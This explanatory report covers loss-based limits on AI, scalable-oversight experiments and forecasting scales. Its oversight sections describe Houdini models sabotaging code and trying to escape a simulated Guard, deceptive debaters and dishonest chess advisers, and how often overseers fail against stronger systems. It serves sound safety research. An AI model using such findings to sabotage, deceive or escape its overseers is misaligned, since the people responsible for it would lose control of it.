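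OpenAI published losses for 13 of its models, measured on internal code that it had kept out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, these figures convert as follows:

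| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

An improvement from 37% to 47% per token separates an early chatbot from a system that does original mathematics. Because this improvement multiplies across tokens, the better model gives the actual text of a 100-token passage a probability almost ten billion times higher (e^23). The lead can therefore look tiny or enormous depending on how much text counts as one trial, as with poker matches of different lengths.

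A model's loss does not by itself show what the model will be able to do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

#### Comparing losses

A loss is an average per token, so it depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models assign exactly the same probability to a 3,000-character file. One divides the file into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.90, while the other divides it into 900 tokens and has a loss of 1.00. Dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters gives 0.30 for both. Mowshowitz warns that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

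The results also depend on the test text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a similar curve for Anthropic, the rival company that Jared Kaplan co-founded. Each company tested its models on its own code, so the two curves show progress within each company but not which company is ahead. A shared test set would help, provided no company trained on it.

Loss also can't fall to zero, because even a perfect predictor can't know what a programmer will name a variable. The lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is unknown. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would have removed 59% of the avoidable loss if that minimum were 0.60, but only 33% if it were 0.30.

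These uncertainties affect claims about acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of unseen code to test on.

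#### Similar loss, different capability

Perplexity also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's chart, although they were released almost three years apart. But over the same period, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, and the Epoch index rose by 26 points.

Kaplan uses two OpenAI models to show that models with similar loss can differ in capability. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Epoch's public scores show a similar gap of 12 to 14 points, depending on the version of GPT-4o. The extra capability came after pretraining, when OpenAI trained o1 to reason through problems.

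Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* looked for the same effect in open-weight models. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index still rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was about the same whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture. Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over to the leading companies' models, especially if a limit on perplexity led those companies to put more effort into later training.

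#### A basis for limits

Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to pass one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". None of the three has said where the first limit should be.

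Kaplan supports shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to basing a limit on it. Kaplan argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The comparison of GPT-4o and o1 supports at least the first point, since a limit just below 0.904 would have allowed both models or neither.

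Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" would allow a limit that combines loss with the Epoch index or with tests of particular dangerous abilities, so that a company couldn't avoid it by moving its effort to later training. Loss would still be useful because developers can measure it before a model has learned to act as an assistant.

Perplexity also lacks a natural reference point for human ability, which Altman and Brockman need because they want to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. A person could try to guess the next token of a program, but excellent programmers have no practice at this, and their scores would be a poor measure of how well they write or check code. The loss can keep falling long after models predict better than every human, without showing how far ahead they are at anything else. Altman and Brockman say that the first limit should depend on whether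 people can still monitor what models do, so researchers would have to test human overseers to find the corresponding loss.

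## Experiments on how large a gap an overseer can handle

Altman and Brockman want to limit AI before people lose the ability to monitor it. That point may come after AI matches human ability, because checking work is often easier than doing it. A chess player who would never find a forced checkmate in five moves can usually confirm one that somebody else has found, by trying each reply. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured this difference on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger models they tested solved 60–74% of the problems but judged proposed solutions correctly 76–91% of the time. Part of the difference comes from guessing, which succeeds more often on a yes-or-no question.

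Overseers can also use tools, extra time and other models. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on difficult tasks than the assistant alone or people working without it.

Oversight capacity is the largest capability gap across which an overseer still catches errors or deception at an acceptable rate. It depends on the task and on the help available, and a figure for it is meaningful only with a scale for the gap and a required success rate.

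### Separate ratings for overseer and overseen

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate how oversight success depends on a rating gap. Language models play games in which a Guard oversees and a Houdini tries to get past it. Each model gets one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, because it may be better at one role than the other. The usual Elo formula then converts the difference between the Guard's rating and the Houdini's into the Guard's chance of winning.

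These ratings apply only to one game. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They related the two ratings with a line in three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game and its game rating is flat. Above that level, each extra point of general rating adds a fixed number of points to the game rating, which is the slope of the line's middle part. Above a second threshold, the line is flat again because the model already plays as well as possible.

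The first test used a simple counting game in which players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then answering each of the opponent's moves with the number that makes the two add up to 5. Models' ratings followed the three-part pattern, levelling off once models discovered this strategy.

The researchers then used four oversight games to estimate how likely a chain of overseers is to succeed. In the chain, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the Guard for an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

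Suppose a Guard has a 200-point lead in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability, both slopes are 1, and the final Houdini is 500 general points above the first Guard. With one step, the Guard is 300 game points behind and succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps, each Guard is 50 points behind and succeeds 43% of the time, so the chain succeeds 18% of the time. With three steps, each Guard is slightly ahead, but the chain's success rate falls to 16% because there are more chances to fail.

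Here are the estimates for the four games, using the best number of steps for each:

| Game | The Guard's task | Guard's slope | Houdini's slope | Success across 400 general points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side of an argument | Positive | Near zero | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | Steeper | Less steep | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | Nearly flat | Steep | 10.0% |
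| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Positive | Near zero | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would pick the true side in Debate half the time, while a random player would almost never win the other three games, so Debate's higher success rate doesn't by itself show that it is much safer. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a paper on deception in negotiations between language models, summarises the results as success rates below 52%. That is accurate, but it gives the impression that oversight succeeds about half the time, when the estimates for three of the four games are close to 10%.

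### Why the slopes matter more than the gap

The straight-line part of the model leads to a simple formula for oversight in one step. Let *A* be the Guard's lead in game points over a Houdini with the same general rating, and let *m* be the Houdini's slope. Against a Houdini that is *D* general points stronger, the Guard's lead is *A* − *mD*. If the required success rate corresponds to a lead of *R* points, then:

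largest tolerable gap = (A − R) / m

The Guard's own slope matters when both sides improve. Each general point that both gain changes *A* by the Guard's slope minus the Houdini's. Suppose *A* is 600, the Guard's slope is 1, and the Guard must win at odds of 10 to 1, so *R* is 400:

| Houdini's slope | Tolerable gap now | Tolerable gap after both gain 200 general points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 600 |
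| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 |

A 200-point gap is comfortable in the top row, just tolerable in the middle and too large in the bottom. The slopes also determine whether an overseer that keeps pace with AI in general ability becomes safer or less safe over time. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend oversight methods in which the overseer starts ahead and gains more from general ability than the system it oversees.

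Favourable slopes aren't enough if the overseer starts too far behind. In Wargames, stronger Houdinis hardly did better than weaker ones, yet the estimated success rate was the lowest of the four games. The Guards probably struggled there more because they started at a low level than because of the gap.

The required success rate matters just as much. A 99% success rate requires a lead of about 800 points, more than the 600 in the example, so with both slopes at 1, the Guard would have to be about 200 general points stronger than the Houdini. A Guard as strong as the Houdini can therefore be too weak, even though a weaker one is enough in other cases.

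Even a 99% success rate may be too low if oversight has to work repeatedly. If each round has an independent 1% chance of failure and one failure means losing control permanently, the chance of keeping control falls to half after 69 rounds.

### How reliable the 400-point estimates are

Engels and colleagues tested 14 models with Chatbot Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points above it. The estimates extend the fitted lines beyond the strongest model and assume that neither side's rating levels off.

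In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis hardly exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. The 10% figure for a 400-point gap comes from extending a steep Houdini line and a nearly flat Guard line. If either line bends outside the tested range, the figure could be badly wrong. The researchers used a statistical criterion to choose between a straight line and versions with flat sections, but they could only compare how well each fitted the results from the models available.

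A slope can also reflect a skill other than the one its game is supposed to measure. Stronger Houdinis did better at Backdoor Code because their sabotage worked more often. When the sabotage did work, Guards were no more likely to miss it if it came from a stronger model. The steep slope is therefore evidence about programming ability, but little evidence of whether stronger models are better at hiding things.

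Another problem is that Chatbot Arena's ratings measure which answers voters prefer. Voters may reward a pleasant style, which Engels and colleagues suspect explains some of the scatter among weaker models in the counting game. If models become so good that voters can't tell their answers apart, the rating gap will shrink even as the difference in ability grows. An oversight limit expressed in Arena points would then be least reliable for the systems that people find hardest to judge.

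The method also relies on additivity, since it predicts every contest from one Guard rating and one Houdini rating. Tang and colleagues tested the underlying model on people's votes between language models' answers and rejected it. A Guard might do unusually badly against one Houdini, perhaps because the two have similar blind spots. In a chain, the same blind spot could cause failures at several steps, so multiplying the steps' success rates as if they were independent could give the wrong overall success rate.

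The samples were also small, with 20 questions in each debate dataset and 50 Wargames for each pair of models. The main debate results used questions about common misconceptions. On another dataset, stronger judges were hardly better than weaker ones, so even the encouraging slope for Debate depends on the questions.

No people played in these games, and people don't have Chatbot Arena ratings, so the results can't show where a human overseer would fall on the scale, or how many points above that person an AI system could safely be.

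### Debate when the judge can't read the text

Debate is the most tested method of overseeing a stronger system. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker model or a person decides who is right. Researchers hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

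Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In earlier research, people who had read the stories scored about 89% on similar questions, so debate made up for almost all of the human judges' disadvantage.

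Khan and colleagues also gave the debaters Elo ratings for how often they persuaded a judge. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, because being persuasive helped models more when they argued for the right answer than for the wrong one. In consultancy, more persuasive models made judges less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) relates this to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A more capable AI system can therefore improve or worsen oversight by the same judge, depending on the procedure.

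In this experiment, the debaters had access to a text that the overseer did not, and this gap has no obvious equivalent in rating points. Debaters could quote passages and have a program verify the quotations. An overseer checking a difficult proof, by contrast, may have the whole proof and still not understand it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge couldn't see a source text, but it had little or no advantage when the judge and debaters had the same information and differed only in ability. Stronger debaters improved judges' accuracy, but by less than in earlier experiments.

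### Debate when the judge is less capable

Later experiments have concentrated on gaps in ability. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. They measured the gap by comparing how often the judges and the stronger models answered correctly without help:

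| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge after the models try to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| The better of the two strong models, alone | 64.6% |

The judges improved by 30 percentage points with debate. This gain is less impressive than it sounds because one of the two models was always right, so a judge could have scored 50% by choosing between their answers at random.

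In the collaborative method, the models look for the point their disagreement depends on, and either can change its answer. This did better than debate, especially with the weakest judges. But the models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then accepted their answer almost every time, so accuracy depended little on the judge's ability. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are broadly honest, so their result doesn't show how large a gap an overseer could handle if both models tried to mislead it.

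Elasky and colleagues let one model propose a solution and another criticise it. They scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions. This table compares the judge's score after a debate with its score after hearing only the proposer's defence:

| Debater / judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in judge's score (points) |
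|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the instructions |

The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain these results. The gap is almost the same in the last two rows, at 8.7 and 8.5 percentage points, but of those two judges, debate clearly helped only the Qwen one. Debate also helped across the two largest gaps, although those pairs worked on logic puzzles and the other three on programming.

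The results better fit a different gap, the one between critic and judge in recognising whether a solution is correct. Debate helped when the critic was better at this than the judge, but in the two pairs where it failed, they were about equally good. Those judges also checked the work themselves less often once a critic had spoken. Among the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts, the share that involved independent checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

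This explanation is tentative, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, because it rests on only five pairs. It suggests that tests of oversight should measure how well each side checks work, since the gap in how well they solve problems can be a poor substitute, and that some gap is useful, because a critic who knows no more than the judge has little to add.

The largest recent test with people comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people without expertise in the topics, which were scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. These are some of the results, including those for AI judges that the researchers hadn't given any beliefs in advance:

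| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, individually | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, voting in groups weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Consultancy didn't help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate produced a statistically significant improvement, but their final accuracy was still a modest 57.6%. The debate percentages are consistent with a group of 92 individual judges, which would make the margin of error about ten points, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance. GPT-5.2's final accuracy was much higher, so the contrast between humans and AI in the paper's title refers to improvement, not final accuracy.

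Overseers may be able to handle a larger gap if they can decline to judge difficult cases. Among people who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% chose the right answer. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the sample. Someone else would have to judge the remaining cases, which are probably harder.

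Carro and colleagues used benchmark leaderboards to choose AI judges weaker than the debaters. They had no comparable score for people, so they recruited non-experts. The experiment therefore shows that debate can help people across a gap, but it doesn't measure the size of that gap.

### Advice from stronger chess players who may be lying

Chess lets researchers measure people and their advisers on one scale. In an experiment called "Lying to Chess Players for Alignment", a weak player faces an opponent who would normally win. Three stronger players advise her, but only one is honest and the other two want her to lose.

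*Deception Chess* describes the first game, played in November 2023. The weak player, Alex, had a strength equivalent to about 800–900 on the US Chess Federation scale, and the advisers ranged up to about 1500–1600. Their opponent was a chess program that the organiser rated at 1200–1300. With a 400-point gap, Alex would normally expect to score about 9%.

Alex won by concentrating on judging the suggested moves instead of working out whom to trust, and afterwards thought it 70% likely that the wrong adviser was honest. Alex found judging moves much easier than thinking of them, and recognised many of the suggestions as good moves that would otherwise not have come to mind.

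The result is weak evidence that a gap of about 700 points is safe, because the dishonest advisers mostly gave good advice at first to win trust, and the program then made mistakes that ended the game before any of them could do much damage. One dishonest adviser did talk Alex out of the honest adviser's move by inventing a danger, but computer analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the bad-faith advice may have saved the game.

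The second game had a wider gap. The advised player was new to chess, and the advisers were rated around 1900 on Chess.com. The player lost after following dishonest advice to make a disastrous capture. The honest adviser had objected, but could explain little beyond the next move or two in terms the player could follow. Oversight might be expected to fail this way as a gap grows, but the player was also short of time and confused about how to write down moves.

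The organiser never ran a third game. With one win in two games, the 95% confidence interval for the advised player's chance of winning runs from about 1% to 99%, even before allowing for the differences between the games. The advisers were also amateurs with little practice at deceiving people in chess, so the games can't show what a system trained to deceive could achieve.

More games could turn this into a useful measurement. Researchers could record each player's rating without advice, then measure how much advice raises or lowers it as the advisers become stronger. The limit would be the gap at which the player does no better with a mixture of honest and dishonest advisers than alone. One commenter suggested automating the experiment with language models that can consult chess engines of different strengths. That would make hundreds of games practical, but people would still have to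 play some of them before anyone could apply the result to human overseers.

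## How the scale changes the forecast date

Overseers who know the largest capability gap they can handle will also want to know when AI will exceed it. If AI has already passed the limit, they can find the date on any scale. A program that matches human experts in March has a rating difference of zero in March, an expected score of 50% and a strength ratio of 1. The same is true of any other fixed level, such as a 400-point lead. An order-preserving transformation can't change the date, because it keeps every level on the same side of the limit.

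To predict when AI will match human experts, a forecaster has to assume how its performance will change until then. Assuming that it will keep rising in a straight line means something different on each scale.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system is 400 Elo points below human experts at the start of 2022 and 200 points below at the start of 2024. A forecaster draws a straight line through these two measurements and extends it:

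| Scale | 2022 | 2024 | Parity | 400 Elo above experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo difference | −400 | −200 | 2026 | 2030 |
| Expected score | 9% | 24% | mid-2027 | 2033 |
| Strength ratio | 0.10 | 0.32 | 2030 | about 2114 |

All the dates come from one formula. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the levels measured at times *t*₁ and *t*₂, let *L* be the limit, and let *f* convert a level into the chosen scale:

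date = t₂ + (t₂ − t₁) × [f(L) − f(x₂)] / [f(x₂) − f(x₁)]

On the strength-ratio scale, parity is 1, so the line reaches parity in 2024 + 2 × (1 − 0.316) / (0.316 − 0.100), or 2030. The limit at 400 points above experts is a ratio of 10. The line gains about 0.11 a year, so it doesn't reach that limit until the next century.

Inverting the ratio gives very different dates. The experts' odds against the AI system fall from 10 to 1 in 2022 to about 3.2 to 1 in 2024. A straight line through those figures reaches parity in August 2024 and the 400-point limit that November.

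A forecaster can get any parity date after the last measurement by choosing the scale. If the 2022 level scores 0 and the 2024 level scores 1, any parity score above 1 ranks the three levels correctly. But extending a straight line through the two measurements puts parity in early 2024 if its score is 1.1 and in 2122 if its score is 50. Two measurements therefore can't determine a date unless the forecaster has some other reason to prefer one scale.

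Parity forecasts become more reliable as the gap closes. Suppose the system keeps gaining 100 Elo points a year, and the forecaster redraws each line using the gaps at the start and middle of 2025, which are 100 and 50 points. The three parity dates in the table then fall within about two months of each other, in early 2026. But the dates for the 400-point limit still range from 2029 to 2050. Correctly predicting parity on one scale therefore doesn't show that the same scale will work far above human level.

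The size of a margin also depends on the scale. Suppose regulators let AI go as far above experts as this system was below them in 2022. In Elo, the limit is 400 points above experts. In strength ratio, the system was 0.9 below parity, so the limit is 1.9, or only about 110 Elo points above experts. Regulators who want the date of an observed crossing to be beyond dispute need to state the limit as a level of performance, such as odds of 10 to 1, rather than as a distance.

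When results are averaged across games, the choice of scale can affect even whether a crossing appears to have already happened. Suppose an AI system is 800 points above experts at one game and 200 points below them at two others. Its average rating difference is +133 points, which suggests it has passed them, but its average expected score is 49%, which suggests it has not. Converting ratings to expected scores preserves the order within each game, but it can move the average to the other side of parity.

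### Forecasts of parity with expert forecasters

In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger extended a straight line of this kind in October 2025. The best model on ForecastBench then had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, and the leading score was improving by about 0.016 a year. They projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028, and got November again when they repeated the exercise in January 2026. On a podcast shortly before the first projection, the statistician Nate Silver had guessed that AI would need 10–15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

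The Forecasting Research Institute announced probable parity in July 2026, four months before the projected date and well inside the interval. Cowen's guess was much better than Silver's. But the institute hadn't ruled out a small remaining gap, so it's hard to say exactly how good the forecast was.

Metaculus extended a line through peer scores and forecast that individual models with a simple prompt would match its professionals in June 2027. A team of its best bots was level with the professionals by spring 2026, but those bots also used specialised software. That software was equivalent to 6 to 12 months of progress, which would move the forecast date to between June and December 2026, and combining ten bots into a team would move it earlier still. The team's result therefore doesn't refute the forecast for individual models, which remains open.

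ForecastBench also differs in asking only yes-or-no questions, while some Metaculus questions ask for a number or a choice among several answers. Metaculus gave its simple bots current news and averaged five forecasts from each, while ForecastBench's own models got neither advantage.

To isolate the effect of the scale, we can keep the data fixed and change only the units. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 0.131 on ForecastBench, and GPT-4.5, from February 2025, scored 0.101. Here is when a line through those two scores reaches the superforecasters' 0.081:

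| Scale on which the line is straight | Parity |
|---|---|
| Brier score | June 2026 |
| Square root of the Brier score, as in the Brier Index | August 2026 |
| Logarithm of the Brier score | October 2026 |
| Logarithm of the Brier score above an assumed minimum of 0.06 | July 2027 |

The first three dates span only four months, because the remaining gap was smaller than the improvement the models had already made. Bastani and colleagues used ordinary Brier scores with more models and forecast November 2026, so the choice of models mattered about as much as the choice among those three scales.

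The last row assumes that nobody can score below 0.06, because some events are unpredictable, and that AI removes a constant share of its avoidable error each year. This is one way the last stretch could be the hardest, as Bastani and colleagues warned it might be. Nobody knows the true minimum, but the row shows that the choice of scale alone could produce a gap as large as the one between the institute's forecast and Metaculus's, though in this case the different bots are a better explanation.

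In October 2025, AI was projected to reach parity in March 2026 on market questions and in June 2026 on dataset questions. The projected date for the overall score, which averages the scores on the two question types, was November 2026, later than both. This can happen because no single model matched both records. OpenAI's o3 led on dataset questions, and GPT-4.5 led on market questions. A forecast of when AI will beat experts at everything can therefore be later than the forecast for every separate skill.

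By January, the projected date for market questions had moved from March to August 2026, while the date for dataset questions was still June. If Cassi's narrow lead on market questions in August wasn't luck, the January projection was about right.

### Whether a straight line would have predicted Deep Blue

Chess allows a much longer test than forecasting benchmarks, which cover only a few years. AI Impacts puts the best chess program at about 800 Elo in 1957, 2902 in 2006 and 3558 in July 2020. The 1957 figure comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't appear to give a source for it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

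A straight line in Elo from 1957 to 2006 rises by 43 points a year. In 1997 it reaches 2516, 335 points below Kasparov's peak rating of 2851. A program with that rating would expect to score 13% against him, or less than one point in a six-game match. The line doesn't reach 2851 until late 2004, so it would have put Kasparov's 1997 defeat seven years too late, even using data up to 2006.

Part of the error comes from comparing Deep Blue, a purpose-built supercomputer, with Rybka, the program that held the 2006 rating and ran on ordinary computers. Winning the match also doesn't mean that Deep Blue deserved a higher rating than Kasparov, as AI Impacts notes. A forecast of when a program would first win a match needed to allow for special hardware and luck, which a rating line doesn't include.

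A forecaster working before 1997 would have had a harder time. Suppose the best program in 1977 had a rating of about 1826, which put it exactly on course for 2851 in 1997. Underestimating that rating by 100 points would have moved the line's forecast to 2001, and overestimating it by 100 would have moved it to 1993. An error that size was quite possible, since the Swedish testers made a 100-point correction in 2000.

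Elo does much better as a description of the whole period. The next table takes the trend from 1957 to 2006, assumes that it was a straight line on one of three scales, and extends it to 2020:

| Scale | Predicted rating in 2020 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 3503 | −55 |
| Expected score against Kasparov | 3030 | −528 |
| Strength ratio | 2946 | −612 |

If the starting point in 1957 is 1200 points, the top of the range usually given for early programs, the Elo prediction falls to 3388, which is still far closer than the others. Elo probably did better because computing power grew exponentially and each doubling of search tends to add a similar number of rating points. It predicted well how far engines would get in the 14 years after they passed humans, but it predicted the most famous date in computer chess poorly.

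The same history can look gradual or sudden, depending on the scale. A program that gains 43 Elo points a year takes about 38 years to go from 800 points to a tenth of Kasparov's strength, and only nine more to match him. Its strength as a fraction of Kasparov's would barely change for decades and then rise rapidly, even though its Elo rating rose by the same amount every year.

### Superintelligence as a multiple of a human gap

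People who forecast AI more advanced than today's often define it by how far it surpasses the best humans. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has one of the most explicit definitions. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

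"Twice" needs a unit, and the group chose standard deviations. To rate an AI researcher, the group imagines an unlimited supply of human researchers produced by the same process as the real ones, perhaps on parallel Earths. It then converts the AI system's percentile among them into a number of standard deviations above the average on a normal curve. If the top researcher at a company is three standard deviations above the median, an AI researcher has to reach nine.

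About one researcher in 740 would be at least three standard deviations above the median, and about one in 10^19 would be at least nine above it. Far fewer than 10^19 people have ever lived, so data about people cannot show what a nine-standard-deviation researcher could do.

The AI Futures model also converts standard deviations into useful work, focusing on research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, each standard deviation multiplies the value of a researcher's experiments by roughly the same factor, up to some limit. Suppose someone three standard deviations above the median chooses experiments worth 3.7 times as much as the median researcher's. Then someone nine standard deviations above chooses experiments worth 3.7³, or about 50, times as much.

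Other units would be just as natural. One could measure the gap directly in the value of experiments. The top researcher is 2.7 units above the median, and superintelligence starts 5.4 units above that, at 9.1 times the median's value. One could also measure how rare a researcher is. Going from one in two to one in 740 multiplies rarity by 370, and multiplying by 370 twice more gives one in 100 million.

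To turn these definitions into dates, assume that research taste improves by three standard deviations a year, the AI Futures model's rate at the 2025 pace of progress, and that the pace doesn't change:

| Unit for "twice the gap" | Standard deviations above the median | Time after matching the top researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 9 | 2 years |
| Rarity, counted in multiples | 5.6 | 10 months |
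| Value of experiments | 5.1 | 8 months |

The AI system and its progress are the same in every row, but the different definition makes the wait in the first row more than twice as long as in the second.

Assuming steady progress in standard deviations is also a choice. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* considers two ways to extend progress past the best humans. Each tenfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) could make an AI system about 20 times rarer in the human ranking, or it could add about 1.2 standard deviations, with what the author calls huge error bars. The two methods give similar results near the top of the human range but diverge quickly beyond it. Going from three standard deviations to nine takes five tenfold increases at 1.2 each, but about twelve if the system gets 20 times rarer each time.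 The author prefers standard deviations because ranking seems to understate progress at that level, but this is a judgement about a range no human has reached.

Changing how many standard deviations a skill is assumed to improve each year can move a forecast by 20 months. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures model by splitting research taste into two skills. The first is choosing small experiments whose gains survive at full scale, which researchers can measure. The second is recognising whether a measured gain has any real value, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve by three standard deviations a year at the 2025 pace, the model predicts that AI will match top experts at virtually everything in June 2027. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation a year, the date becomes February 2029. Nobody has a good way to measure half a standard deviation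 of the second skill, so the difference between the dates rests mostly on intuition.

### Automated programmers on several scales

The AI Futures Project also forecasts a nearer milestone, an automated coder. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The December 2025 model estimated the date mainly by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons, and the result depended heavily on the shape of the extrapolated curve.

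On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling appears as a straight line. AI Futures Project researcher Daniel Kokotajlo preferred a curve that bends upwards, and found that replacing it with a straight line delayed the forecast date for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Shortening the doubling time to about four months, in line with the recent trend, moved the straight-line forecast to 2030.

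Kokotajlo argues that the curve should bend upward because AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length. Its horizon will then be infinite, which steady doubling can never produce. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. The argument is reasonable if a horizon means the length beyond which a human does better. But it doesn't show when the curve should start bending, and the forecast date depends on that.

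It's also unclear what horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo asked whether a horizon of one month at an 80% success rate would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, which would take nearly three and a half years at four months per doubling.

Critics doubt that the horizons apply to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so it would delay a forecast by only about 20 months. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer, because the real horizon starts lower and also grows more slowly.

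By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred to forecast with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, rather than time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they concede that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They subtract one from the uplift, since a useless tool has an uplift of one, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would have an uplift of 20. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the forecast date in May 2028.

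Uplift has a clearer finishing line than time horizon, but the scale still matters. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, ending in April 2026. Here is what different straight lines through those two figures imply for an uplift of 20:

| Quantity that rises in a straight line | Time from 4 to 20 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of (uplift − 1) | 5 months | September 2026 |
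| Logarithm of uplift | 10 months | early 2027 |
| Uplift | 41 months | September 2029 |

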